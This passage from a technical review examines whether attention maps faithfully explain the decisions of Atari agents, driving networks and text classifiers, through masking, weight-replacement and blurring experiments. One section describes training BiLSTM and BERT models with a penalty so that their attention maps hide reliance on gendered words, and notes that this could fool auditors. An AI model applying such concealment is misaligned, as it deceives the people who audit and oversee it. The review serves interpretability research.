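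The third test is the most direct check on the dark regions. Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the head's maximum to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and let the agent play. This could have made a large difference. For example, if the largest weight is 0.1 and a hundred other cells have weights of 0.009 each, the cut-off removes 90% of the attention. The agent's scores, as a share of its normal scores, were as follows.

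| Game | Score with small weights removed |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12% |

Mott and colleagues concluded that removing the small weights did not hurt play. With 15 games per condition, the results are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a loss of about 10% in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man. A total score can also hide individual decisions that depended on the faint regions. Because the test leaves the bright regions untouched, it can't show that the agent used them.

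### Planning and tripwires

In videos of the agent's attention maps from Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, attention ran along the corridors ahead of the player, and when a ghost appeared on one path, the agent attended to another or took it. Mott and colleagues described this as forward planning. The blurring test gives that description some support, because the agent's output was sensitive to points along the highlighted path. But an agent that only checked nearby corridors for ghosts and turned away from them would produce much the same maps and the same sensitivity. Offering the agent two routes that look alike near the player and differ only further along would test for planning, but Mott and colleagues did not do this.

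The second interpretation was that the agent sets up "tripwires". In Space Invaders, two bright spots followed the player's ship, one on each side, and the ship moved away when a bullet crossed one of them. In Breakout, attention spread out around the ball and then narrowed to a point on its path. The paddle moved once the ball reached that point.

Part of this idea has some support. Mott and colleagues calculated how much of each attention weight came from the content part of the query and how much from the position part. In the driving game Enduro, one head's weights came mostly from position, and its bright area stayed just in front of the player's car, so that head seems to attend to a place rather than an object. Nobody tested whether an object crossing that place triggers the action. Another head could be tracking the bullet, and the agent could move the ship when the bullet gets close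 enough. Editing the weights to shift the bright spot, then checking whether the ship dodges earlier or later, would help decide between these explanations.

### Ways around the bottleneck

The cells in the Atari agent's grid draw on overlapping areas of the screen. The sizes of the agent's filters imply that each cell depends on a square of 20 by 20 pixels after the two convolutional layers, and 36 by 36 after the recurrent layer, although neighbouring cells are only 8 pixels apart. The content of a bright cell may therefore come from an object two cells away, and information about an object under a dark cell may have reached the controller through a bright neighbour.

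Each cell also carries information from earlier frames, which the recurrent layer in the vision core stores. If that layer applies its filters to its own stored state, as such layers normally do, information can move one cell further at every step. The grid is 20 cells wide and the agent acts on every fourth frame, so at Atari's 60 frames per second information could cross the whole screen in under a second and a half. The design allows this, but nobody has shown that the trained agent moves information that far.

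The controller's memory also makes it harder to explain a single action. A ghost that the agent attended to two seconds ago can still affect its next turn, even if the current map is dark there. Saulières classes attention maps of this kind as explanations of single actions, but for an agent with memory the bottleneck argument applies only to the whole series of maps up to that action. Even that series omits the previous action and reward, which reach the controller without passing through attention, so an agent could, for example, learn to alternate left and right from its previous action alone.

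Finally, a region that is dark on the attention map can still affect the agent's decision, because the agent computes a key for every cell and the attention weights depend on all of them. If a ghost had been in a dark corridor, the corridor might have been bright and the agent might have turned around. In that case, the corridor's emptiness was one reason for the agent's move, but the attention map doesn't show this.

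### Passing on positions alone

Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, closed several of these gaps with a much narrower bottleneck. Their agent cuts a 96 by 96 image into 529 overlapping patches and applies attention to the raw pixels, so no earlier layer can mix information from different places or times. The softmax makes the attention weights from each patch sum to one, and the importance of patch $j$ is the total weight it receives from all patches, $\sum_i A_{ij}$. The agent keeps the ten most important patches and passes on only the coordinates of their centres. A controller with 16 recurrent units therefore receives 20 numbers per step, with no information about what the patches contain. Selecting the top ten patches has no useful gradient, so Tang and colleagues trained the agent with an evolutionary algorithm.

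The agent has only 3,667 adjustable parameters, but it averaged 914 points in a car-racing game (900 counts as solved) and 1,125 in a Doom fireball-dodging task (750 counts as solved). It also handled irrelevant changes to the scenery well. With a new floor texture in Doom, it scored 1,120, while another agent that compressed the whole image fell from 959 to 218.

This agent's failures are easier to explain than those of most networks because its design limits what can go wrong. When Tang and colleagues added a false lane beside the real one, the agent crossed over and drove on it. The selected patches had moved to the false lane, and the controller could not distinguish the two lanes from the patch coordinates alone.

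Even so, the map is harder to interpret than it looks. Tang and colleagues trained another version of the agent with random noise in place of the grass. It selected only patches of noise, yet it averaged 577 points. Presumably the controller used the positions of these patches to infer where the road was not. If so, the map showed what the agent was avoiding, which a viewer could mistake for what it was following.

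A follow-up study also raises doubts about whether the agent uses the fireballs. Pinto and Tavares (2025), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, replaced the square patches with regions of uniform colour and passed the centre of just one region to the controller. In the Doom task, the resulting agent tracked the rightmost monster and moved rhythmically from side to side. It could not see the fireballs, because an earlier step that reduces the number of colours had removed them from the image. It scored 931, which was not significantly different from the 959 of a patch-based agent trained on the same reduced budget. The monsters aim at the player's current position, so constant movement avoids many shots. Pinto and Tavares suggest that the patch-based agent's controller may also rely on rhythm and ignore the fireball positions it receives. If so, the white squares over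 the fireballs in its maps are misleading about why the agent moved, even though they correctly show what the controller received. Feeding the controller false fireball coordinates would test this conjecture. A version of Pinto and Tavares's agent with ten regions scored 1,193 and appeared to react to fireballs more, so fireball positions are probably useful to an agent that uses them.

### Separate maps for the action and the expected reward

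The Atari agent's four heads all feed one controller, so a viewer can't tell from a map whether a bright region affects the action or the estimate of future reward. *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues, 2021) gives each output its own map. The network splits into two branches after a shared vision core, and each branch multiplies its features by its own mask of numbers between 0 and 1. The policy mask applies only to the branch that chooses the action. All the recurrent memory sits before the masks, so anything the agent remembers has to pass through the current mask to affect the current action. The vision core still mixes information from different places and moments. The mask values also don't have to add up to 1, so the network isn't forced to leave any region dark.

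To test the policy mask, Itaya and colleagues inverted it, replacing each value $M$ with $1-M$. Mean scores fell by more than 90% in all six games, for example from 640 to 1.8 in Breakout. This shows that the network depends on something like its normal mask, but it is weak evidence about particular objects. Inverting the mask suppresses the bright regions and amplifies the dark ones, which gives the later layers a pattern unlike any from training, so scrambling the mask might have lowered scores as much.

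In Seaquest the submarine must surface when its oxygen runs low, and the policy mask highlighted the oxygen gauge at those times. Itaya and colleagues pasted in a full gauge just before the submarine refilled. The mask stopped highlighting the gauge at once, and the submarine rose for two more frames before diving. The full gauge had changed the agent's behaviour, although the mask was dark over it when the submarine turned. One explanation is that the mask highlights the gauge only when oxygen is low, so the later layers can use a dark area there as a sign that oxygen is not low.

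### Lining the map up with the screen

Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, addressed the mixing of places. They noticed that bright spots in the attention maps of Mott and colleagues' agent often appear beside the objects they seem to belong to. In Space Invaders, one head's spots are shifted to the top left of the enemies and another's to the bottom left.

Overlapping filters cause part of this shift. Take an image $W$ pixels wide and a filter $L$ pixels wide that moves $S$ pixels at a time, giving $N=(W-L)/S+1$ positions. To draw the map, software stretches the $N$ weights evenly over the image. A pixel at distance $l$ from the left edge of window $m$ (counting from 0) is then misplaced by

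$$D=(mS+l)-\left(m+\frac{l}{L}\right)\frac{W}{N}$$

With $W=160$, $L=8$ and $S=4$, there are 39 positions. The first covers pixels 0 to 8, but the map shows it over pixels 0 to 4.1, so content near the right edge of the window is displaced by almost 4 pixels. Further layers increase the displacement. It is zero if the filter moves by its full width each time ($S=L$).

Pham and Cangelosi therefore put non-overlapping filters before the attention layer. They put ordinary overlapping filters after it, where these can help learning without blurring the map. The agent produces one map instead of four, but each input is still a stack of four successive frames, so a moving ball leaves a trail of attention.

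The new maps are sharper and easier to match to objects, but Pham and Cangelosi judged them by eye and did not test whether the agent used the highlighted objects. The maps looked clear in all 57 games regardless of how well the agent played, and a network trained on one game still produced sensible-looking maps on another. A map can evidently pick out objects even when the agent's decisions are poor. They also criticized the older agent because its maps were hard to understand in games such as Boxing, where it scored well. Misalignment may be the cause, but a map can also be hard to understand because the agent relies on something people wouldn't think to look at.

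### What each design guarantees

These guarantees follow from the structure of each agent and hold however it was trained.

| Design | What a dark region guarantees | What can still influence the action |
|---|---|---|
| Mott and colleagues | The cell adds almost nothing to the answers at this step, provided the small weights are negligible in total | Content that spread to other cells, the controller's memory, the last action and reward |
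| Tang and colleagues | The controller receives neither the content nor the position of the patch at this step | The patch's effect on the vote, positions remembered from earlier steps |
| Itaya and colleagues | Features at that cell are close to zero when they enter the final layers that choose the action | Content that spread to other cells, the pattern of the mask itself |
| Pham and Cangelosi | The features of exactly that tile of the screen are scaled down | Faint features that later layers amplify, the pattern of the weights |

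None of the designs guarantees that the agent used a bright region, and in one driving network most bright regions were irrelevant. Kim and Canny (2017) trained a network to imitate human steering from video, with attention between the vision layers and the output (*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*). They grouped the bright areas of each map into blobs, blanked out the pixels under one blob at a time, and checked whether the steering predictions got worse. On two datasets, 62% and 58% of the blobs had no real effect.

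Kim and Canny think this is to be expected, because the attention layer has to pass on anything that might matter, and later layers determine whether it does. Their network attended to trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand, much as a driver might glance at a roadside object before recognising it. The percentages may be somewhat too high, because blanking one blob at a time misses redundant cues such as the lane markings on either side of the car.

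Limiting how much information passes through attention can reduce the number of irrelevant regions in the maps. *Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) added attention with such a limit to the driving model ChauffeurNet. The maps became sparse, often highlighting only particular vehicles, and accuracy rose slightly, whereas conventional attention had lowered it.

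## Evidence from replacing a model's attention weights

A network can produce the same output from different attention weights, as the three-region example showed. Researchers have studied how often this happens in trained networks, and how different the weights can be, by overwriting a trained network's attention weights or training a second network to use different ones, then recording the effect on the output. Most of this work is on text classifiers, and in 2019 it led to a dispute about whether attention weights explain predictions at all.

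### Why text classifiers

Text classifiers make these experiments easy. A typical one has an encoder that turns each word into a vector, a single attention layer that takes a weighted average of the vectors, and a final layer that turns the average into a prediction. An experimenter can therefore change the weights without rerunning the encoder. A classifier also chooses among only a few categories, so a changed answer is meaningful. Serrano and Smith (2019) point out in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that translation has far more possible outputs, so almost anything might change the result.

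None of the experiments in this section tested an agent, but the classifiers have a lot in common with the Atari agent of Mott and colleagues. The encoder corresponds to the agent's vision core, and the final layer to its controller. In many of the classifiers the encoder is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so the vector at each word can carry information from any other word, much as a cell in the agent's grid can carry information from elsewhere on the screen. Results that depend on this mixing probably carry over to such agents, though those that depend on a single yes-or-no output may not.

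### Jain and Wallace's three tests

If attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace tested both expectations in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They used seven binary classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones or detecting a diabetes diagnosis in hospital notes, and some question-answering and inference tasks.

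The correlation test compared attention weights with gradients, calculated with the attention weights held fixed, and with leave-one-out scores, which record how much the prediction changes when a word is deleted. Jain and Wallace compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On the two-way tasks, the average correlation between attention and gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47 for the BiLSTM. The two rankings agree on about 54% of pairs at 0.08, which is little better than chance, and on about 74% at 0.47.

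With a simpler encoder that processes each word on its own, the correlation was between 0.65 and 0.81. A short derivation shows why. Let $s$ be the classifier's score, $x_t$ the input at word $t$, $h_t$ the encoder's vector for that word and $\theta$ the weights of the final layer. With the attention weights held fixed,

$$\text{simple encoder: }\ \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t}=\alpha_t\,\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t},\qquad \text{BiLSTM: }\ \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t}=\sum_k \alpha_k\,\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_t}$$

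In the simple network, a word's own attention weight multiplies its whole gradient, so the weight and gradient agree to some extent by construction. In the BiLSTM, the word affects the score through every position, and its own weight appears in only one term of the sum. The low correlations therefore seem to come more from the encoder than from the attention layer, as Jain and Wallace suspected. By the same reasoning, maps from Tang and colleagues' agent, which applies attention to raw pixels, should match each region's influence on its decisions better than maps from an agent that first mixes information from across the image.

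Gradients and leave-one-out scores may be unfaithful too, as Jain and Wallace acknowledged. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) concludes that a correlation with them, high or low, is no evidence of whether attention is faithful. That is a little too strong, because leave-one-out intervenes on the input and measures a real effect of deleting a word, even if it misses words whose contributions are redundant. The many irrelevant words in a long text may also add noise to $\tau$, but noise alone would not explain why gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention.

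The other two tests replaced the weights, and they need two distances. Total variation distance (TVD) compares predictions, and Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares sets of attention weights:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)=\frac12\sum_i|\hat y_{1i}-\hat y_{2i}|$$

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\frac12\,\text{KL}[\alpha_1\,\|\,\bar\alpha]+\frac12\,\text{KL}[\alpha_2\,\|\,\bar\alpha],\qquad \bar\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1+\alpha_2}{2}$$

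Here $\text{KL}[p\,\|\,q]=\sum_k p_k\ln(p_k/q_k)$. JSD is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum, $\ln 2\approx0.693$, when no word has a nonzero weight in both sets. The weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, which gave the same score in the three-region example, have a JSD of 0.23.

In the permutation test, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and took the median change in the prediction. Many predictions hardly changed, even when one word had originally received a large share of the attention. In one negative film review, the original map made "waste" look largely responsible for the prediction, yet shuffling changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

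The adversarial search looked for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged:

$$\text{maximise } \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\hat\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\hat\alpha)\big)\le 0.01$$

For the same review, it found weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same output. In most datasets, many texts had alternative weights that were close to the maximum distance from the originals. The clearest exception was hospital notes that the network classified as showing diabetes. For those notes, changing the weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words reliably indicate the disease.

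A TVD of 0.01 is negligible for a film review, but may not be for an agent that samples its actions. It allows the agent to choose differently about once in every 100 steps, and after one different turn the agent sees different images. Repeating the search on an agent would require letting it act with the new weights and comparing whole episodes.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the other two tests. Their first objection was that a network computes its attention weights from the text, using components trained together with the rest of the network, while Jain and Wallace had set the weights independently of those components. Jain and Wallace had found alternative weights for individual texts, but no model that would produce those weights.

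Their second objection was that attention can provide an explanation even if it isn't the only one. The existence of alternatives is also unsurprising. An average film review in one dataset has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights while preserving only one output, and it could choose a new set of weights for each review.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, the first of which checks whether a task needs attention at all. They fixed the weights to be equal for all words and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, where the task is to tell world news from business news. They dropped AG News and another news dataset because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". That is a good reason to leave out those datasets, but it doesn't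 show that a network already trained with attention makes no use of it, since the equal-weight results come from a different network that couldn't learn to weight words differently.

They also trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points to see how much the attention maps would vary from that alone. The maps were quite stable on short film reviews. They varied a lot on hospital notes for patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there are less surprising.

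In the third test, a simpler network that processes each word separately used the BiLSTM's attention weights. If the weights are higher for informative words, this network should do well with them. The table shows its F1 scores with weights from four sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
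| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights were more useful to the simple network than the weights it learned on its own, so they are far from arbitrary. The adversarial weights came from a BiLSTM trained to make the same predictions with different attention, and the simple network performed poorly with them on three of the four tasks. The comparison on Diabetes is not quite fair, because the adversarial BiLSTM had itself become worse at that task (F1 of 0.690). The gap on the film reviews is better evidence, because the adversarial BiLSTM there stayed about as accurate as the original.

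The adversarial weights did as well as the originals on Anemia, where the task is to tell chronic from acute anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed this to a skewed dataset with a few highly predictive words, which kept the adversarial weights closer to the originals than on the other tasks. But the JSD between the two sets of weights was still about 0.58 out of a maximum of 0.69, so two very different attention maps worked equally well.

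The guide test shows only whether the weights point to words that are informative by themselves, which is a fact about the words and the task. The BiLSTM may not have relied on those words in the same way. An adversarial network may also have moved the useful information to other positions and attended to it there, so that its weights suit its own vectors but are useless to a network without the same encoder.

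The fourth test was the adversarial training itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new model $a$ to match the predictions of the original model $b$ while moving its attention away:

$$\mathcal L=\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}[\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b]$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on making the attention differ from the original model's. One set of learned parameters had to work for every text, which made the task harder than Jain and Wallace's search, and the predictions generally drifted further for a given change in attention. Still, the reply reported adversaries on all four datasets with a JSD above 0.4 and about the same F1 as the original model. It thus confirmed part of what it criticized, that equally accurate models can have quite different attention maps, although the original experiments had exaggerated the effect.

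Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, turned this test into a score called AtteFa. They trained one adversary, divided both distances by their largest possible values, and took the ratio:

$$\text{AtteFa}=\min\left(\frac{\text{TVD}/0.5}{\text{JSD}/0.693},\,1\right)$$

A score near 0 means the adversary could change its attention weights freely without affecting predictions. On six real datasets, BiLSTM models scored between 0.01 and 0.12, and models that encode each word separately scored between 0.19 and 0.44. In an artificial task with one informative word per text, the BiLSTM scored 0.03 and the model that encodes words separately scored 0.82. When at least three quarters of the words were informative, both kinds of model scored close to 0.

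A low score can therefore mean only that a task offers many interchangeable clues. High scores are also hard to interpret. If the original model is always certain and the adversary outputs 50% every time, the score is near 0.5. Several of the artificial tasks gave almost exactly that result, with adversaries that classified badly. The method also covers only two-way classification with a single attention head. The Atari agent has four heads, and an adversary could change every map just by swapping their roles.

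### What turned on the word "explanation"

Some of the disagreement was about definitions. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that some researchers call any plausible account of a decision an explanation, whether or not it is faithful. Under that definition, an attention map can still be an explanation if a second set of weights produces the same output, and researchers should evaluate the map by asking people, which Jain and Wallace had not done. Jain and Wallace wanted to know which words were responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that for this purpose it matters whether very different weights would produce the same output.

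A faithful explanation need not be the only possible one, though. If a robot turns because of a door, it still used the door even if a stripe on the floor would have been enough to make it turn. In the film review, by contrast, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the encoder's vectors left the prediction unchanged. The map recorded the weights correctly, but the feature a viewer would notice, that "waste" is brighter than "was", made no difference to the prediction.

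By the end of the exchange, both sides accepted that more than one attention map is usually compatible with a given prediction. The guide test had also shown that learned weights contain information about which words matter for a task. Wiegreffe and Pinter considered it still largely unanswered whether a large weight on a word leads the model to its prediction. Neither side tested whether a word pushed the model toward or away from its output. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) argues that a faithful explanation should also identify this direction. Attention weights can't do this because they are never negative.

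### Erasing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith tested whether a classifier's decision changed when they set chosen attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. Without rescaling, the average vector would have shrunk towards zero in a way that never happened in training. Their tasks had five or ten categories, such as question topics and star ratings.

In networks that attended to whole sentences, erasing the sentence with the largest weight changed the decision for only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. Erasing a random sentence changed it less often, so the weights were somewhat related to influence. One reason the figures are low is that a text may repeat the same information. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

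Erasing several items at once deals with redundancy better. Serrano and Smith removed items in order of attention weight until the decision changed, then compared this with other orders, including one that ranked items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. This gradient measures how strongly an item's vector pushes the decision, regardless of the size of the weight. In all 16 networks with an encoder, the texts whose decision changed sooner under the gradient order outnumbered those whose decision changed sooner under the attention order by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the gradient times the weight, a version of the weight-times-value account, was often only slightly better than ranking by the gradient alone. In these networks, then, an item's vector was a better guide to its influence than its weight was.

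The encoder again made a large difference. Without one, far fewer items had to be erased to change the decision, and attention weights ranked the items about as well as gradients or better. Encoders that mixed each word only with its two neighbours on either side gave results in between. When a network with a recurrent encoder attended to hundreds of words, Serrano and Smith often had to erase a large fraction of them before the decision changed. Their method differs from Jain and Wallace's, so this is good support for the idea that mixing before the attention layer is why attention weights don't reliably reflect influence.

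Later researchers applied the same approach to whole attention heads. According to Kadem and Zheng, Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time. They found that most heads contributed little and that those with the largest average weights were not necessarily the most important.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

In the experiments so far, the maps of ordinary models were at worst accidentally misleading. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models whose maps were misleading by design. They picked a set of "impermissible" words, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the training objective:

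$$\mathcal R=-\lambda\log\left(1-\sum_{t\in\mathcal I}\alpha_t\right)$$

where $\mathcal I$ is the set of impermissible words. The penalty is zero when these words get no attention, and it grows without limit as their total share approaches 1. For BERT, one version penalized the head that gave them the most attention, in case an auditor inspected the heads one by one.

Pruthi and colleagues chose tasks in which the impermissible words were helpful or even essential. In one, the correct label was the gender of the pronouns in a biography. In another, the models had to tell surgeons from other physicians, using data the researchers had skewed so that gender was a strong clue. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the share of attention on the impermissible words.

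| Task and model | Trained without the words | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (below 0.001%) |
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.4% (0.08%) |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0% | 97.2% (99.7%) | 97.1% (below 0.001%) |
| Film reviews, BiLSTM | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 60.6% (0.04%) |

In the gender task, the BiLSTM's attention to the pronouns was practically zero, although it could not have reached 100% accuracy without them. Hiding worked less well in the film-review task, where each text was a review followed by an unrelated sentence and the whole review was impermissible. The BiLSTM lost much of its accuracy on that task, but BERT did not.

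The models used the pronouns despite giving them little attention weight, in two main ways. The BiLSTM copied information about the pronouns into the vectors of other words before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining weights on the pronouns to zero, the BiLSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. A simpler model, which could not move information between words, made the pronouns' vectors much longer, so that a tiny weight multiplied by a long vector still had a large effect. Its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test.

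Both methods undermine the bottleneck argument for agents, which assumes that dark regions of the map contribute almost nothing. An agent with a recurrent vision core could use the first method, and an agent whose value vectors can be any length could use the second. This isn't evidence that ordinary agents hide what they use, because ordinary training has no penalty that encourages hiding. But it is a concern for audits, because a developer who wants to conceal what a model uses can produce a clean attention map with little downside.

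The manipulated maps also convinced people, though the study had only three participants, all graduate students. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the occupation predictions when they saw the original maps and 0% when they saw the manipulated ones. They rated the manipulated maps almost as trustworthy as the originals (2.67 versus 3.00 out of 4).

### Tests from 2026

More recent experiments have studied models other than text classifiers. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, redirected attention in four small language models, the largest with about 3 billion parameters. Earlier research had suggested that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model keep track of context, so Dangal and Shakya added a constant $\delta$ to the attention scores of these tokens before the softmax, in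 every layer and head, and measured whether the models predicted text better.

At the highest setting, $\delta=2$, average attention to such tokens five positions back rose by 16% in one model (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and 24% in another (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). These are relative increases, and only a small part of the total attention moved. Predictions from GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not measurably improve. OPT-1.3B improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, but that result comes from only two runs.

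Dangal and Shakya concluded that attention of this kind mostly describes a model's processing and does not drive it. Their experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. Adding 2 to a score multiplies the weight by about 7.4 before rescaling, so an increase of 16% to 24% means that rescaling cancelled most of the change. They also checked the increase only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 or more. Adding the same amount in every head could also help some heads and harm others. The experiment does show that extra attention to supposedly helpful tokens does not always help.

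Dangal and Shakya also compare how well models retrieve a fact from earlier in the text. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. This fits the view they reject, because OPT's attention also falls off less with distance, but they present it as the opposite of what one would expect from attention. Their case is better supported by the finding that both models retrieved facts more accurately as the distance grew and average attention fell, although the spacing between the facts changed too.

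Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, found that the same attention mechanism can be faithful in one setting and not in another. The study analysed a fake-speech detector that combines hand-designed acoustic measurements with WavLM, a large pretrained speech network. The measurements supply the queries, and attention distributes weight over 13 of WavLM's layers. The resulting map shows which stages of processing the detector uses, not which parts of the recording.

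Won removed each of the 13 layers from the attention calculation in turn and recorded how much the error rate rose. For replayed recordings of real speech, removing layers with more attention generally raised the error rate more (rank correlation +0.62, $p=0.03$). For synthetic speech the correlation was −0.28 ($p=0.35$), which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 layers. The attention map was equally stable in both settings, staying nearly the same each time it was recalculated on random resamples of the recordings.

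Removing the whole attention branch helps explain the difference. For replayed speech, the error rate rose from 2.00% to 2.76%, so the detector was using the branch. For synthetic speech, it fell from 2.19% to 1.52%, so the branch slightly hurt performance. The detector could work without the branch because the final classifier also receives a plain average of the 13 layers, which bypasses attention. Many agents have a similar path around attention, such as a memory or a residual connection. A map that passes an intervention test in one environment may therefore fail in another where the agent relies on that path instead.

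## Evidence from masking and blurring what the agent sees

Altering the image an agent receives reveals any effect on its action, even if the information bypasses attention. A saliency map made by masking or blurring the image can therefore be used to check an attention map, as Mott and colleagues did. But these saliency maps have their own problems, which limit how reliable the check is.

### Blurring one spot at a time

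Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed the blurring method for agents with recurrent memory that see one grey 80 by 80 frame per step. For each location $(i,j)$, the method mixes the current frame $I_t$ with a blurred copy $B_t$ to get an altered frame $I'_t$:

$$I'_t=I_t+M_{ij}\odot(B_t-I_t)$$

Here $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask $M_{ij}$ is a bell curve centred on the location with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so the blur is strongest at the centre and almost absent 15 pixels away. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring because a grey square would add colours and edges that were not in the game. Blurring the ball in Pong mostly makes its position less certain.

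The agent then processes the altered frame, with all earlier frames left intact. The location's score is half the squared change in the policy's logits, the numbers (one per action) that go into the final softmax:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j)=\tfrac12\left\|\pi_u(I_{1:t})-\pi_u(I'_{1:t})\right\|^2$$

Suppose the logits for "left", "stay" and "right" are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.0, 0.7 and 0.4. The changes are −1.0, 0.2 and 0.3, their squares add up to 1.13, and the score is half of that, 0.565. Repeating this for every fifth pixel in each direction gives 256 scores, which software enlarges to cover the frame.

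Squaring hides whether the ball made "left" more or less likely. The score can also be high when the policy has not changed. If blurring lowers all three logits by 1, the score is 1.5, but the softmax gives the same probabilities.

Dark areas on these maps can mislead too. As the ball approached the agent's paddle in Pong, the map was bright over the paddle and dark over the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a precise series of moves. But they blurred only the latest frame, so an agent that remembered the ball's position and speed from earlier frames could have produced the same map. Blurring the ball in several consecutive frames would help distinguish these explanations.

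### Agents trained to use planted hints

Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on a case with a known answer by adding "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. One group of agents saw hints that encoded the action a strong expert agent was most likely to choose, while a control group saw random hints. Both groups learned to imitate the expert and scored at least as well as humans, and the researchers could not tell the groups apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly between the groups in all three games tested.

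The researchers then showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that used the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

Without the maps, 67.7% of participants thought the hint-using agent relied mainly on the ball, while with the maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels. This is good evidence that the method can expose a strong, unwanted cue and that non-experts can notice it. However, this was an easy case, because the cue was in a fixed place away from the action. Everyone saw the videos in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from watching the agents a second time. Even with the maps, about 42% did not pick the control agent.

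### Separating the chosen action from the others

The blurring score adds up changes over all actions, so it can highlight things that have little to do with the action taken. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from chess. The engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap two enemy pieces, and White's queen plays no part in the trap. Removing the queen makes all of White's moves much worse, so older methods highlight the queen.

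The SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) method starts from the agent's Q-values, which estimate the future reward from each action. It removes a feature, such as a chess piece, and compares the original state $s$ with the altered state $s'$ in three steps.

1. A softmax over the Q-values gives the chosen action $\hat a$ a share $P(s,\hat a)$. The drop in this share is $\Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$.
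2. A second softmax leaves out the chosen action. The divergence $D_{KL}$ between its results for $s'$ and $s$ measures how much the other actions have changed relative to one another, and $K=1/(1+D_{KL})$ turns this into a similarity score between 0 and 1.
3. The saliency of the feature is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$S=\frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

In this example, the agent chooses the first of three moves, which have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0. The table compares SARFA with the blurring score, which for these numbers is half the squared change in the Q-values.

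| Effect of removing a piece | Half the squared change | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three values fall by 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the chosen move's value falls, by 2 | 2.0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Only the second move's value rises, by 2 | 2.0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

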